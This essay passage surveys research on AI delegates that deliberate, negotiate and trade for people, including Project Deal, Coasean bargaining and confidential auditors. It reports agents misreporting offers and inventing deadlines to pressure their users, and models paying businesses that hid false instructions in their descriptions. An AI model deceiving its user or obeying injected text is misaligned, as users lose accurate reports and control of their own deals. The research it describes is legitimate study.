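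Users could correct their delegates' opinions, but of the 91 people whose delegates ran on the site's own software and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied. Those who did make corrections often softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting", and one complained of not understanding the opinion at all. The designers had instructed delegates to take a clear position and avoid words like "however", so the overstatement is not surprising. A correction changes only that opinion and the memory used for future ones, so if a delegate has made the same mistake in 50 discussions, its user has to find and fix each one by hand.

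The winning statements tended to be vague. Two AI judges rated how directly a policymaker could act on them, giving averages of 1.5 and 2.2 on a five-point scale. Statements from a single language model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 2.9 and 3.9, but the judges disagreed sharply about how well those statements represented the group. Both judges worked from the delegates' profiles and opinions, so their scores cannot show whether the users themselves would have chosen the same winner.

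### Bargaining through personal agents

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes that AI delegates settle everyday conflicts by making deals. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. The proposal builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbors could reach a private settlement if bargaining were cheap and easy. Usually it is neither, so governments impose general rules. Krier argues that people could make millions of small bargains instead if everyone had an AI advocate that knew their preferences.

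Suppose a bar wants to hold an outdoor concert that is worth 100 to it. The noise would cost each of 50 households 1.40, or 70 in total. If the households have a right to quiet, the bar can pay them any total between 70 and 100, and both sides will be better off. The deal creates a gain of 100 − 70 = 30, so it is worth making only if negotiating it costs less than that. If reaching an agreement with each household costs 2, negotiation costs 100 in total and the deal won't happen. If AI agents can do it for 0.10 per household, negotiation costs 5, which leaves a gain of 25 to share.

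If the bar instead has a right to make noise, the households would have to offer it at least 100 to cancel. Quiet is worth only 70 to them, so the concert goes ahead. It takes place under either rule, but the rule determines whether the households are compensated. Krier accepts that agents cannot choose the rule, and would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. A family short of money may also sell its quiet for much less than a rich family would. Krier's remedies include public vouchers for agents and equal votes, instead of payments, on questions of community values.

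Some households may also hold out for more. If one demands 20 instead of 1.40, the total rises to 88.60 and the bar still pays, but if two do, the total reaches 107.20 and the deal fails. Krier suggests that neighbors form a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and everyone receives the same amount, so exaggerating mainly risks losing the deal. This works well if the noise bothers everyone equally. But a family with a newborn might need 10, and once payments depend on need, people again have a reason to exaggerate.

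A reader of Krier's essay also objected that some of the effort agents would save is useful because it shows what people really want. A resident who spends an evening at a council meeting about noise probably cares about it. If people can have agents file a thousand objections with almost no effort, officials lose that signal, much as employers do when applicants use AI to send out hundreds of tailored résumés.

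Krier says the state must still enforce contracts and prohibit catastrophic acts, because nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen. Rulers are a harder case, since no outside authority can hold them to their promises. Krier hopes that public records of agents' deals and automated audits would discourage abuses. But the bar pays its neighbors only because they have a right that a court will enforce. An AI or a government that could override the court would have no need to pay, so this kind of bargaining depends on someone else preventing domination.

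### Confidential checks on a bargain

In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Alex Obadia (2026) similarly envisions agents that negotiate for people and verify that others keep their word. Forethought's sketches describe in more detail how this might work. Each side's delegate would read that side's documents, ask about its priorities and talk to a neutral AI mediator, which could hear both sides' secrets without passing them on. The delegate would return with a proposed deal and explain why it could not get more. During the talks, it would consult its user only when a point was important and it was unsure what the user wanted.

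Forethought accepts that people will sometimes gain by misleading even a neutral mediator, and that a rule that fully removed this incentive would also prevent many good deals. It also says that nobody has worked out how to make a delegate serve a person's real interests instead of pleasing them in the short term. For now, it recommends using such systems for small matters, such as setting the office thermostat.

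Forethought's confidential AI auditor could check whether the parties to a deal were keeping it, such as an agreement between two AI companies not to train models above a certain size. It would report its answers to the questions they had agreed on, how complete its access was, and whether anyone had tried to mislead it.

The hardest part is making sure the records are real. A company could cheat by fabricating convincing records, so Forethought suggests starting with prototypes that try to tell a real environment from a counterfeit. Each side would also need proof of what software the auditor was running. Early versions might check financial accounts or supply chains, where a mistake would do less damage than in an arms treaty. Even a perfect auditor could only report a violation, and the other party would still need a way to penalize it.

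### What happened when agents traded

The most realistic trial so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let versions of its AI model Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each person had a $100 budget and was interviewed for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade. The agents then made 186 deals without human approval, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. One person ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard they already owned. Still, participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

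Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which nobody exchanged goods. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, a seller with an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with one paid $2.45 less. These are large differences when the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

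People with the weaker agent did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with the stronger agent rated theirs 4.05. Twenty-eight people had a different model in each of the two mixed markets and ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers at an AI company trading with colleagues, but they could compare several results side by side, which an ordinary customer could not.

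A person who can't tell a good bargain from a poor one has no reason to switch agents. This is a problem for Krier's argument that competition will make agents loyal, which relies on users quickly spotting a bad agent and switching. A consumer group could help by giving many agents the same tasks and publishing the results.

The disadvantage of weaker agents does not seem specific to Claude. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated bargaining over 100 real products and found that stronger models got better deals. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) adds that people may differ in whether they have an agent at all and in how many they can run. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two possible remedies, a basic agent for everyone and rules that match agents of similar ability, but doubts that the problem will be easy to solve. It also points out that agents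 could reduce the inequality of power between online platforms and their users.

Agents can also choose badly for reasons unrelated to their opponents' strength. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market with up to 100 AI customers and 300 AI businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the software showed them the three most suitable businesses. But every model strongly favored the first offer it received, which gave fast businesses an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slow ones. Longer lists of search results made outcomes worse. Some models also sent all their payments to businesses that had hidden false instructions in their descriptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick. The researchers had no real customers whose reactions they could measure, and newer models may do better. They concluded that agents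 should assist people rather than replace them, especially when the stakes are high.

### Whether people improve their agents' decisions

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An advisor suggested a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved for the player without asking. Players could also ignore the AI and move by themselves.

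When asked which they would use again, 44 percent of players chose the advisor and 19 percent chose the delegate. But the delegate seemed to produce the best results. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved 54 percent of the possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, the coach 3 and the advisor less than 1. The delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help. The researchers think players weakened the advisor's suggestions by going back to cautious, even swaps. Advice was also harder to use because players had only 60 seconds for each turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the AI.

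*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In 11,200 simulated negotiations, agents got 13.7 percent more on average when they could consult a user, played by another AI model, who also had to approve the deal. There was no gain when the user only said things like "I'll leave it to you", and about half the gain when the user spoke up only at the beginning.

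The two results are compatible because Zhu and colleagues measured what the whole group gained, while Pan and colleagues measured what one side got. An involved user made agents bargain more aggressively, which helped most in games about dividing a sum of money or agreeing on a price. The user's involvement made no significant difference in the two games where both sides could gain by trading things they valued differently. People may therefore help their agents win a larger share at the other side's expense without helping the two sides find a better deal.

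When a user was present, agents also misbehaved toward that user in 14.3 percent of games. Some misreported the other side's offer, and others invented a deadline to hurry the user into accepting. This happened even with passive users. The user could not see the messages between the agents, so they had to decide whether to approve based on a report that might be false.

### Where help becomes replacement

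A delegate might at first ask its user before every decision, later only before important ones, and eventually only send a monthly summary. Each change saves time, but together they can amount to the gradual disempowerment of one person. To tell when a delegate has gone from helping its user to replacing them, researchers could look at who sets its aims, whether the user can understand and reverse what it does, and whether the user's own skill and participation decline.

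Researchers could test who sets a delegate's aims by changing the user's instructions while keeping the same model, then changing the model while keeping the same instructions. If the model makes more difference, the delegate is representing its developer's choices more than its user's. Project Deal comes close to this test. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices that people had set, but changing the model did. The asking prices also mattered, so people kept control of part of the aim, though they had much less control over how hard their agents pursued it.

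Researchers could measure understanding by asking people what their delegate had agreed to, and why, before letting them look it up. They could also test whether people catch mistakes by occasionally inserting a false opinion, with users' advance consent. Habermolt gives its users wide powers to reverse what a delegate has done, but 83 of 91 people never used them, so these powers offer little protection unless the delegates were nearly always right. People had no veto in Project Deal or in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Some results cannot be reversed, such as sleep lost to a concert, so a delegate should ask first. It should also show the other side's actual offer next to its own summary, because Pan and colleagues found misreporting.

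Skill and participation take longer to test. Researchers could take people's delegates away after a year and compare these former users with people who never had a delegate. They could test whether the former users can still explain what they want, understand an opponent's reasons and negotiate a compromise, and whether they still vote and go to meetings. None of these prototypes has produced such evidence. *Agora* (2026) describes a system in which people instead practice finding consensus with AI characters based on real people's views. If it works, its users should need less help over time.

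Another purpose of deliberation is to let people hear arguments that can change their minds. When delegates do the discussing, their users may never hear those arguments. *Habermolt* acknowledges this and leaves open whether users learn anything from reading the results. A council could receive a statement that a thousand delegates ranked first and find the residents as divided as before.

How much this matters depends on the task. People lose little if they forget how to haggle over a used bicycle. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents, predicts that users will weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. That is reasonable for shopping, but when a citizen saves time by accepting a vote that doesn't quite match their views, the result also affects everyone else.

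### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can reply that most people take no part in public decisions now. Only 0.9 percent of the text messages inviting people to Taiwan's online assembly led to a valid response. A nurse who works nights is unlikely to attend a planning hearing, so without a delegate the nurse's views usually go unheard. Krier similarly argues that homeowners who would lose from a new building turn up to oppose it, while the many people who would gain from lower rents may not know about the hearing. Ten thousand agents could find each other and speak for them. Elected representatives already make decisions for thousands of people whose opinions they can only guess, so an imperfect delegate could still be an improvement.

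I find this persuasive as a reason to experiment, but leaving people unrepresented can be better than representing them badly. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites experiments in which people could pass their votes to other people. The groups did worse than when everyone voted or when people could abstain, partly because voters found it hard to judge who would make a good delegate. An AI delegate that guesses its user's opinion may likewise add a vote for the model's view and make turnout look high. Habermolt's designers tell delegates to admit when they have no clear idea of their user's position, which I think is sensible if the delegates follow the rule.

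A city could test the defenders' claim by randomly offering some residents a delegate, others a five-minute questionnaire and the rest only the usual public hearing. It could then see whether delegates brought in night workers and renters who would otherwise have been absent. It could also pay a sample of those residents to study the question and vote themselves, then count how often their delegates had voted the same way.
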